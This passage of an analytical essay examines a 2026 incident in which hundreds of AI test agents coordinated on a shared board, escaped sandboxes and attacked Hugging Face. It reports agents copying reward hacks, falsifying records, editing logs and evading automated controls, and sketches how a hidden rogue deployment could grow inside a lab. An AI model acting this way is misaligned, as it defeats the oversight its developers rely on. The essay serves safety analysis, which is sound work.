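That line changed the setting, but it was meant to imitate a trait of the model, because OpenAI had trained its internal model to collaborate. Slocum and colleagues call the line a rough approximation of that training. It shows that encouraging teamwork can make models behave this way when they otherwise rarely do. It doesn't establish whether OpenAI's training had the same effect, though OpenAI thinks it did.

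The third test left requests for help where an agent could find them and measured whether the agent shared ways around the restrictions. The results differed sharply between two versions of the same model family. GLM 5.2 reasoned about the other agents only 2% of the time, even after clear signs that they existed. In the same setting, its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92% of the time and then frequently shared what it knew.

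The last test offered a route to the answers on a simulated Hugging Face. Agents tried to break in at very high rates, and some attempted attacks that the researchers had not meant to make possible. When asked afterwards, the agents recognised that they had cheated. The high rate is less surprising because the task's documentation gave the location of the answers and the route was much simpler than the real one. An agent with few other things to try may also concentrate on the one opening it has.

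The other agents in these tests were simulated, and the researchers had to guess what notes to leave for the second one. Many agents also suspected they were being tested, most often on whether they would invent an answer to an impossible task. That suspicion probably affected the results, but it doesn't set these agents apart from the July agents, who knew they were taking ExploitGym.

Some agents in the second test broke into the experiment itself. They downloaded its source code, read how it would score them, and inferred that posting a request for help would earn a better score. So they posted one, although this was the misbehaviour the researchers were trying to measure. The team excluded these runs from its rates, but they still tell us something about the models. The agents adopted a behaviour only because a grader seemed to reward it, much as o3 had in the tests where the grader's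 preferences conflicted with the developer's.

### OpenAI's production instructions

After the attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The agents in OpenAI's July tests had run with light, generic instructions. When OpenAI instead used the instructions and surrounding program from its public products, the rate could drop more than 100-fold. The product instructions for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

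This very large effect supports the accident view, because OpenAI had chosen to leave these protections out. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. Its technical report refers to ChatGPT's surrounding program in one place and to Codex's in another. OpenAI also introduced the new instructions and the new program together, so we don't know which caused the effect. The result probably concerns models other than the main July one, because OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer use that model.

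The warning in the July instructions told agents which route would score, and many responded by trying to disguise the route they took. An instruction about which systems they may touch gives them a different reason to hold back. A test that changed only one sentence could show how much of the 100-fold drop comes from that difference.

### More reasoning, more trouble

OpenAI had given its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can use. The more reasoning effort an agent running the main model had, the more likely it was to find the message board and take part. According to OpenAI, agents with extremely large budgets drove most of the incident.

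A longer run would produce this pattern even if the agent's inclinations never changed, because it gives the agent more chances to break the rules. But OpenAI also reports that agents often turned to more forbidden methods as they went on, which suggests that their choices changed as the permitted methods ran out. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare how likely an agent was to break the rules at each step early in its run and late in it. The budget was part of the setting, but the model's persistence in using it came at least partly from training.

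OpenAI's records of that training contain some of the best evidence for a disposition. Over one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit began when the model carried over what it learned in exercises with an official collaboration tool. But the setting was not quite constant, because agents were leaving notes in the package store during the same weeks, and later agents may have found more to respond to.

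### How cheating spreads

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested the influence of other agents directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, but allowed agents to stop by writing "ABORT" and explaining why.

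When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen anybody else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 agents when those working alone received the same sentence, and fell to 4 of 68 in teams when Vaid removed it.

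Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats on three OpenAI models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
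| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Even with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The same record turned GPT-4.1 from a mostly honest agent into a habitual cheat, so other agents' behavior mattered strongly, but only for susceptible models. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

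Agents seem to copy both because the record looks like permission and because it supplies a method that works. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but copying was still common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

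A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted in the record. This may help explain why the few objectors in July had so little effect on the others, although nobody had officially accepted anything there.

The July board looked more like Vaid's networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without labels. Vaid planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds.

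The habit of cheating did not last well. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, 70% against 32% for those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Most of the influence seems to have come from the text in front of the agent, because a goal that the model held across situations would not have disappeared so easily.

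Training could make the effect last longer, because it changes the model's weights, which stayed fixed in these experiments, but Vaid leaves that question open. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and in most of them Vaid had planted the first cheat. Copying a shortcut in a programming exercise is a much smaller step than joining an attack on a company.

### Rare behaviour in a large crowd

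None of these studies could test the model behind most of the July attack, and all of them simplified the setting. Scale is another difficulty, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the roughly 1,200 that METR counted on the board were 6% of the total, and the roughly 700 that joined the attack were 3.5%. At a hundredth of that attack rate, about seven agents would still have joined.

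A small experiment can easily miss behaviour that rare. If one agent in a thousand would do something, 64 runs have only about a 6% chance of showing it, whereas 20,000 runs should produce about 20 cases. Slocum and colleagues tried to get round this by having an AI agent invent scenarios from a general description of the behaviour. The agent reproduced all four steps, but the step of asking other agents for help took far more attempts than the others. Letting a reviewing agent learn from the failed attempts reduced the computing power needed for that step by a factor of 2.2. Because this kind of search looks for settings in which a model misbehaves, it does not measure how common the behaviour is in settings nobody has selected.

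How often agents start something can also be very different from how often they join in. Few agents in the four-step study asked strangers for help, but in July a single request started the main board, and most of the agents already on it later joined the attack. Tests that run one agent at a time can estimate how often an agent would start such a board, but not how many others would join it.

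## Is there a point at which a mishap becomes an agent?

Incidents range from an agent editing a test so that its faulty code passes, which looks like a mishap, to hundreds of agents breaking into another company, which doesn't. Many of the incidents in between differ only slightly from one another, so some people doubt that there is a point at which a mishap becomes an agent.

About ten years ago, OpenAI's boat-racing program circled for points instead of finishing the race. Later agents tampered with programming tests. Models had also escaped from secure test environments before, as Fortune (2026) pointed out in July. A version of Claude Mythos got onto the open internet and, according to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*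 (2026) describes an OpenAI model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could publish them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attack on Hugging Face came after these incidents.

The argument from gradual escalation has four steps:

1. The earliest cases are accidents, because each comes down to a faulty grader or a leaky sandbox.
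2. If one incident is an accident, so is any other that differs from it only slightly.
3. Each incident in the series differs only slightly from the one before.
4. So the latest incident is an accident too, and so is the next one.

The same reasoning works backwards. If we start with an imaginary system that plainly defends its own goals against correction and take away a little at a time, we eventually conclude that the boat-racing program has a will of its own. Steps 2 and 3 cannot be right if they lead to both conclusions.

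Step 3 depends on how finely one divides the series. The agents sent tens of thousands of messages in July, and most were probably much like others sent shortly before. But on 12 May one agent left a note asking for a file it did not expect to get, and two months later hundreds of agents were sharing out the work of an attack. The difference between those two events is large, even if nobody can find a large step between them.

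### The paradox of the heap

Step 2 has the same fault as an old puzzle, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. It seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap either.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Others think that "this is a heap" can be true to a degree. If each grain makes the statement a thousandth truer, no single grain matters much, but a thousand of them take it from plainly false to plainly true. On a third view, there are many acceptable places to draw the line, and a statement is definitely true only if it holds for all of them. On all three views, one grain is not a heap and a million grains are.

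Likewise, some cases would still be clear even if the boundary between accidents and agents were blurred. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island had no goals. A system that secretly copied itself to other machines in job after job to escape retraining would have a will of its own in the sense that matters here. The escalation argument can establish at most that some cases in between have no definite answer, which is no reason to put the July attack in the same class as the valve.

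The comparison with a heap breaks down in two ways. First, a heap grows in only one respect, whereas the 2026 incidents differ in several. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test worked hard to deceive a real person but carried out most of its campaign on its own. OpenAI's agents cooperated in their hundreds but made little effort to deceive people, so neither case is simply closer to being an agent than the other. Second, anyone can count grains, but nobody has checked whether the July agents would have resisted retraining. Some of the doubt about them therefore comes from a lack of evidence, which an experiment could reduce but agreement on a precise meaning for "agent" would not.

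### Measuring the damage

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) measure loss of control without considering motive, using the same scale whether it begins with misalignment or what they call a "pure malfunction". They rate its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm means stopping the AI system from doing anything further and stopping whatever it has already set in motion, which they compare to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall without having to stand the fallen ones back up.

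They reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a price on. They then used the estimated cost in dollars as a stand-in for severity and persistence alike:

score = 100 × log(cost) ÷ log(550 trillion)

Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. A loss of $1 million scores 41 and a loss of $1.4 billion scores 62. Stix and colleagues draw their lower boundary at 62 because a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Anything below that is a deviation. Bounded loss of control is above the boundary, but people can still contain it, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control would be permanent and affect everyone, as human extinction would.

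Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Even the least costly scenario came to about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers who write about loss of control do not usually mean anything as small as a deviation. They also say that none of the boundaries between their categories is exact.

All the 2026 incidents are deviations by this measure. The known harm is mainly stolen data and credentials, systems that had to be rebuilt, and lost working time. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the damage in the July cases as limited, and it is hard to see how any of them could have cost $1.4 billion. Most were also easy to stop once somebody noticed. AISI ended its runs within an hour, and one of Anthropic's models stopped by itself.

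The attack on Hugging Face fits the category less well, because deviations are supposed to be simple to stop at little or no cost. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Dwarkesh Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had set up a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. OpenAI's repairs in early July did not contain the agents, and OpenAI did not find the last running version of the main model's family until 29 July. The attack therefore belongs low on the scale for severity and somewhat higher on the scale for persistence. Stix and colleagues' graph cannot show such a case, because they gave each scenario the same dollar figure on both axes.

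### Counting the warning signs

An incident that does little damage can still be an important warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. It lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. It uses six levels to describe how often these signs appear and whether they appear in tests or in production, meaning systems in real use.

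| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs anywhere |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several studies finding the same sign, or isolated incidents in production |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more signs in the same system; or signs becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
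| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

On 6 August the Institute for Security and Technology, which publishes the scale, put the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. It reasoned that they had moved from test environments into production systems and that all involved acquiring resources without permission. It considered AISI's case the most worrying because several signs appeared together.

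That rating looks too low now, and was arguably too low at the time. The institute itself found three signs in AISI's case (deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources), and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. Three weeks later METR and OpenAI described coordination among hundreds of agents, another Level 3 criterion. Parts of Level 4 also fit, since some agents falsified records and Hugging Face suffered measurable harm, but the incidents were not widespread and the agents responsible were all under test. Level 3 is the best fit, although one could argue for Level 1 by giving most weight to where the agents were running, or for Level 4 by treating any one of its criteria as sufficient.

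The scale still has borderline cases. It has five boundaries instead of one, and each can be disputed. But it is useful because anyone who disputes a boundary has to say which facts they are relying on.

### Small changes in training

Each training update changes a model's weights very slightly, and no single update turns an honest model into a cheat. But these changes can add up. Researchers tested versions of o3 from one training run that had been given false beliefs about their grader, and the early and late versions behaved very differently.

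OpenAI looked for similar trends in the training of the main July model. After the attack, it searched old transcripts, using the chains of thought to identify misconduct it had missed or had not known to look for. Out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding computer systems became more common over the part of one training run that OpenAI examined. This happened especially when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken.

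By contrast, unauthorised messages between agents became barely more common overall, but the number of serious cases rose sharply. OpenAI describes how this messaging could develop. An agent leaves a note in a shared place, perhaps as a reminder to itself or to test how the system works. A second agent finds the note, infers that other agents are present and starts using the same place to collaborate. OpenAI gives an invented example in which an agent puts its answer to one test question into a web address, along with a request for the answer to another.

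Counting only the messages would have shown no escalation. The size of the escalation is less clear. OpenAI published the trends as curves without giving the rates in its text, and it drew the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they may have stayed rare even after a sharp rise. The method also finds only what the model wrote down. OpenAI admits that the boundary was hard to draw during training, because developers often want a model to find shortcuts. When OpenAI did reward a forbidden shortcut, the model became slightly more inclined to take it on the next attempt.

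### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can also change a little at a time, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and engineers had first found damage to a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none. They studied it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. When more damage appeared on later flights, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

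The evening before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in unusually cold weather. They could not prove that the rings would fail, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. They had come to accept as normal what counted as a fault under the original design, though no one had decided to lower the standard. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

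Normalisation is a plausible explanation for the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June that the run could continue, though OpenAI has not explained the advice. To people who test AI models, agents using a forbidden route may not have seemed very remarkable. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* mentions a recent AISI study in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, goes further and claims that OpenAI knew the July model escaped from sandboxes "on a regular basis", but he is a severe critic of the company.

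Past success, like past damage, can be misleading. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, according to OpenAI, earlier models gave up at an obstacle that a later model got past. Such a barrier looks sound until a model is persistent enough to test it.

A second idea from Vaughan's book better fits OpenAI's restart of the tests on 7 July. She used "structural secrecy" to describe how an organisation's divisions and procedures keep one part from understanding what another knows. OpenAI's leaders could not have grown used to the message board, because they did not yet know it existed.

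The escalation argument and the normalisation of deviance involve the same mistake of comparing each event only with the one before. OpenAI originally intended every agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. The note of 12 May was already a departure from that plan, and by the end of June the agents were very far from it.

### Cotra's "more than 50%"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who examined the July transcripts, thinks that the latest step was enormous. Shortly after METR published its findings, she wrote, in a post that Platformer quotes, that it felt "more than 50%" of the way to a complete takeover by AI. She was comparing it with the reward hacking that was publicly known six months earlier:

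| Dimension | Typical case six months earlier | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One agent | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack |
| Cooperation | None | Shared tools, coordinators and volunteers for risky experiments |
| Ambition | Passing one test | Projects that outlasted the agents who began them |
| Deceptiveness | Little effort to cover up | False command records and attempts to alter logs |

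Another jump of this size, Cotra argued, could lead agents to try hard to maintain a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies of a model running without the developer's knowledge or control. She expected the most advanced agents to be capable of this within about six months, or by the end of February 2027. Some readers mistook this for a forecast of AI takeover by that date.

In her interview with Patel, Cotra described how a foothold might grow. The July agents constantly had to watch their budgets, and in the period METR studied they had no permission to start new agents. She thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do so, it would have posted the method to the board. The new agents could then have worked full-time on helping the others cheat. Later they might recruit newly trained models, or corrupt those models' training data, while the company handed more and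 more of its research to AI. Eventually the hidden group could control the company's AI development, at a time when governments depended on the same systems.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. Cotra's forecast, by contrast, concerns a deployment that could stay hidden and survive attempts to remove it. According to Platformer, Patel thinks the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set one up after 12 July, when they gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, but he doubts that they did.

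The figure of 50% is hard to interpret because it is a share of the distance to a takeover, not a probability, and that distance has no unit. Seven hundred agents are far more than one, but nobody knows how many a takeover would require, or whether the number of agents is the right measure. The second half of the distance may also contain most of the difficulty, such as deceiving a whole company for months and then gaining power outside it. Cotra's four dimensions describe what agents are inclined to do, but not what they are able to do or what access they have, and she relies on rapid progress in capabilities to answer those questions.

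The earlier cases may also be a poor baseline. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whose comments appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. He warned people worried about misalignment against "overclaiming" and looking foolish later. He wrote before Cotra's post and was guessing about the training, but if he was right, part of the jump from earlier cases comes from comparing finished products with an experimental model rather than from six months of change.

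Cotra's case is strongest on cooperation, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also regards as the real cause for alarm. In *Why Hugging Face worries me; space mining; FIve Eyes on AI* (2026), he sees in the attack a "culture of emergent cooperation" and fears that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people do. The transcripts show real cooperation, but it is a little less impressive than that, because it competed with each agent's interest in its own score. The agent that had first proposed the risky experiments on the grader later agreed to run one itself, then backed out. It reasoned that the cheat they already had was probably good enough, and that the experiment had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its own run. Another volunteer asked for two more hours on its own task and gave in only when a coordinator pressed it to keep its promise.

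Cotra's case is weakest on deceptiveness, as she largely accepts. The agents in METR's data barely thought about humans, and the ones that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July were so "loud", in her word, that the security team soon noticed them. She attributes this to circumstances. The agents seem to have taken their ideas for fooling the grader from the paper about ExploitGym. If they had read there that people check the results, she expects they would have tried just as hard to fool people, for example by reading staff messages to find out whether anyone had noticed.

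AISI's incident makes this more believable, because in it an agent invented identities to deceive a person. But OpenAI has locked the main model away, so nobody can test how it would behave if given a different paper. If Cotra is right, the agents had no settled wish to escape human oversight and could have picked up that aim from one paragraph of background reading. That counts against their having a will of their own, but it is not at all reassuring about safety.

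### Does a mild first case count as good news?

According to Scott Alexander, in the same collection on Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen thought people should worry less after the July attack because the first serious case had turned out not to be so bad. Alexander replied that a patient diagnosed with early cancer should not relax because the first symptom is a mild cough. He added that if the first bomb at Pearl Harbor kills nobody, we learn little about the rest of the raid, and that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is no evidence that the centre will be gentle.

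The danger grows in the first and third examples, and has many more chances to do harm in the second. Alexander thinks both apply to AI. The attack removed most of the doubt about whether an AI system would break into a company uninvited, and people already know how much damage hackers can do.

Cowen's inference is not worthless, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is equally unsure between two possibilities. In one, 90% of such incidents are mild, and in the other only 50% are. After seeing one mild incident, they should raise the probability of the first from 50% to 64%:

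0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

That is a modest shift, and it assumes that later incidents will be like the first one. Alexander argues that they won't be, because AI keeps improving. He is probably right, but his comparisons make the case look more settled than it is. Doctors know how cancer progresses because they have seen it in many patients, but nobody has yet seen the whole course of this danger, and defences improve too. The mild outcome does not show that the agents were harmless, since Hugging Face had to shut them out and AISI said that human vigilance had narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

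### Misbehaving or rogue

Samuel Hammond tries to draw a definite line between misbehaving and rogue AI. He defines a rogue AI as one that has escaped from its servers and acts to evade human control. Alexander used this distinction on Astral Codex Ten to class the July attack as misbehaviour.

The agents clearly did not meet the first condition. They sent commands across the internet, but the model itself never left OpenAI's computers. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that somebody could have walked up to the right machine and "pulled the plug". The foundation still calls the agents rogue, because they entered another company's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. The foundation and Alexander agree about what happened but use the word "rogue" differently. The evidence on the second condition is mixed, since the agents evaded many automated controls but mostly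 ignored the people behind them.

The ability to shut the agents down was a real safeguard, but OpenAI did not know that it needed to use it. The company could have stopped them at any time from 8 July, when they got back onto the internet, until 19 July. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that an off switch helps only if people know when to use it.

Hammond's first condition also excludes the case that worries Cotra most. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would never leave the company's servers, and being close to the training of the next model would make it more dangerous. A copy on a stranger's computer that made no effort to hide might be much easier to deal with. A better dividing line is whether people can find and stop every running copy. This line is also somewhat blurry, but it marks the change that would matter most in practice, and investigators can look for it without first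 deciding what the system wants. The July agents had not crossed it, according to the public evidence.

### The treacherous turn

So far the escalation has been visible, at least afterwards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger that developers would not notice until it was too late, which he called the treacherous turn. If an AI system has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and understands that they will change it or switch it off if they find out, its best course while it is weak is to cooperate. It behaves well in every test, the developers trust it with more, and it acts on its own goals only when they can no longer stop it.

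On this account, incidents could become rarer as the danger grew. Bostrom imagined a period in which early AI systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, so people learn from experience that smarter systems are safer. This would be true until a system had a reason to pretend to be safe. A scale based on damage or warning signs would not show the danger until it was too late.

The agents in the July attack broke rules openly, left their reasons in writing and gained almost nothing by it, so the attack was not a treacherous turn. This gives some support to an optimistic reply to Bostrom, that systems will try to deceive people clumsily before they can do it well, and developers will catch the early attempts. Some of the July agents, for example, clumsily edited log files that they suspected were not the records that counted.

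The reply works only if developers respond to the early attempts in the right way. Cotra points out in her Dwarkesh Podcast interview that a company might use a monitor to catch cheating during training, discard the attempts that are caught and train on the rest. If 100 attempts involve cheating and the monitor catches 90, the other 10 still earn their reward, so training rewards only the cheating that the monitor misses. Something similar can happen with whole models. If a company shelves every model that it catches misbehaving and tries a slightly different training method, it may end up with a model that behaves well, or with one whose misbehaviour it doesn't detect.

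The company would have selected for concealment without meaning to, and no system would have to plan it. The result could look from outside much like the turn Bostrom described. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" for a related reason. Because the harm comes later, people may be unable to tell that they are losing control at the moment it happens.

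## Does the answer change what containment requires?

A safety engineer designing a bridge wants to know how often each part will fail under wind, rust and heavy lorries, which aren't aimed at its weakest part. A security engineer designing a bank vault assumes that somebody will look for the weakest point and try elsewhere after failing, so the engineer wants to know the easiest way in, even if people would rarely find it by chance.

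Even if the intrusions of 2026 were accidents, AI laboratories may need more than the first way of thinking, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task may search for weaknesses as hard as a burglar would. Anthropic points out that this is especially likely in cybersecurity tests, which favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and which laboratories run many thousands of times.

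### Two barriers and ten thousand runs

Suppose a laboratory puts two barriers between its agents and the internet, and each fails in one run out of 100. (The numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, 10,000 runs give one expected breach:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The second 0.01 is the chance that the second barrier fails in a run where the first has already failed. With random faults, it may well stay that low. But an agent that gets past the first barrier may find something there that helps with the second, such as a password. If this gets it through half the time, the result is very different:

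10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 50

Testers who tried each barrier separately could still measure a failure rate of one in 100 for each and expect only one breach. Adding a third barrier may not help much. If it failed independently once in 100 runs, it would cut the 50 breaches to 0.5, but if the same discovery opened it half the time, 25 would remain.

These sums still leave out what agents can learn from earlier runs. If the runs happen one after another, the first breach comes on average at about run 200. If that agent leaves a note explaining how it got through, and one in ten later agents finds and uses it, that adds about 980 breaches. Sharing also makes the average a poor guide. Even with the original, independent barriers, there is a 37% chance of no breach in 10,000 runs, but a single early breach could lead to hundreds more. Because agents can share what they learn, the roughly 1,200 that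 METR counted on the July message board were not independent trials.

OpenAI's barriers also depended on one another. On 19 July, agents that had broken into its research cluster read 956 stored secrets, and OpenAI reports that these included credentials from its security monitoring tool. The same intrusion had therefore brought the agents closer to gaining access to the tool whose alert led the company to stop the runs. OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each purpose. For example, high-risk tests will have one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and a separate one in the wider cluster.

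Two barriers can fail together even when nobody is trying to defeat both. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after the event, on transcripts of its own incidents. In September it reported that they missed the worst incident because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated, the same bad argument that had overcome the model's own restraint. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in that incident. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

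### Where the motive makes a difference

An agent's motives make little difference to how strong a sandbox must be, because an agent that wants a good mark and one that wants to escape its developers can use the same gap. The people who build the sandbox need to know how well the agent searches for gaps. Doctors face a similar problem with bacteria, which have no motives but which they must plan for almost as they would for an opponent. A bacterium that can pump one antibiotic out of its cell may be able to pump out another, so a second drug can help much less than its record on its own suggests.

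The motive matters more for when an agent starts searching for gaps in its containment. If it searches only when its task is blocked, a laboratory can prevent much of the searching by confirming that every task has a solution, which Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do. This check would do much less to restrain a system with a will of its own, which might search during an easy task or wait until it expected to succeed.

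A model's motive also affects how much help people can safely accept from it. Anthropic wants its partners to begin by having the model under test try to escape from the sandbox, without internet access and under close supervision, and report any success. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its defences. This makes sense if a model tries to do its assigned task, which here is to find holes. But a model that meant to use a hole later would have a reason not to report it, and the laboratory would then put more trust in a sandbox that was not secure. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence of models like that, so the practice seems worthwhile for now. Still, trusting a model's report that it found no way out requires an assumption about its motives that the escape test cannot check.

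### Circuit breakers and escalation

In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposed different emergency responses to adversarial and accidental loss of control. Loss of control is adversarial when an AI system intentionally tries to undermine human control. Accidental loss includes people becoming too dependent on AI, systems interacting too fast for anyone to oversee, and agents coordinating in ways nobody designed.

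| | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed problem | Systems act too fast or are too tightly connected | Something is working against the response |
| Response | Circuit breakers: automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance | Escalation: deliberate steps of increasing severity, with authorisation from higher and higher levels |
| Mildest measures | Kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
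| Most drastic measures | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |
| Return to normal | Quick, once people have investigated | Only after people have verified that the threat is gone |

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants have systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Gruetzemacher argues that similar devices for AI would be politically easy to adopt and that people could build them now. They should also fail safe, so that a broken breaker leaves the AI system disconnected. Escalation is an idea from the theory of nuclear crises, and it would need authorisation at the national security level.

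The proposal covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, which excludes the 2026 incidents. But OpenAI faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in early July, and it responded much as it would to a routine equipment fault. It repaired the package store and resumed the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

Gruetzemacher recommends breakers for accidents because the dangerous dynamics stop once people break the connection between the systems. In July the dynamics started again because the agents made a new connection. Gruetzemacher treats adversaries differently because they adapt to the response, and these agents adapted too. But they mostly don't fit his definition of an adversary, since they showed little interest in opposing the people who ran them, and he lists unplanned coordination between agents among the accidents.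 He accepts that the categories can overlap. For an emergency response, whether a system adapts seems more important than whether it means to oppose anyone.

A laboratory dealing with an incident of this size can use nearly all the mildest measures in both columns, so it mainly has to decide when to restart. The July relapse favours the adversarial rule. Before restarting, somebody should show that the behaviour has stopped, and closing the agents' latest route is not enough to show this.

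Gruetzemacher also warns that an adversarial system might hide dormant copies of itself and return when people relax their guard. In a much simpler case at OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained control of the store with keys that earlier agents had left behind. A thorough clean-up is therefore necessary even when there is no sign that the agents planned to come back.

OpenAI says its responders are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They do not have to classify the incident while it is happening. Under this rule, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the run that the on-call staff let continue in June. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

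### What the developers changed

A developer that blames the surroundings will repair them, while one that blames the model will retrain or withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of both:

| Developer | Changes to the surroundings | Changes to the model or its training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes, less access to outside networks, and monitors that read the reasoning of its stronger models during tests | Main July model locked away; new training in stopping safely and distrusting unauthorised instructions; GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
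| Anthropic | Live monitors that block escape attempts, stronger sandboxes for high-risk tests, and no live internet access in internal evaluations | More alignment training, repair or removal of training tasks that reward cheating, and new tests for reckless behaviour |

Anthropic's remedies broadly followed its diagnosis. In July, when it thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, it planned mostly tighter controls, wider monitoring and more checks on its vendors, though it also promised more training to address the lengths Mythos 5 had gone to. In September it put much more of the blame on the models. It still maintained that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but added that Claude should behave well when other defences fail. These positions are compatible, because isolation can prevent an incident without changing how a model is inclined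 to act. For example, the suspension of live web access that Southern reported in October keeps the models away from other people's websites during tests, but does not make them any less inclined to work around a restriction.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted its main July model and restricted researchers' access to it. It had also stopped training and running models derived from that model, because they might have inherited the same behavior.

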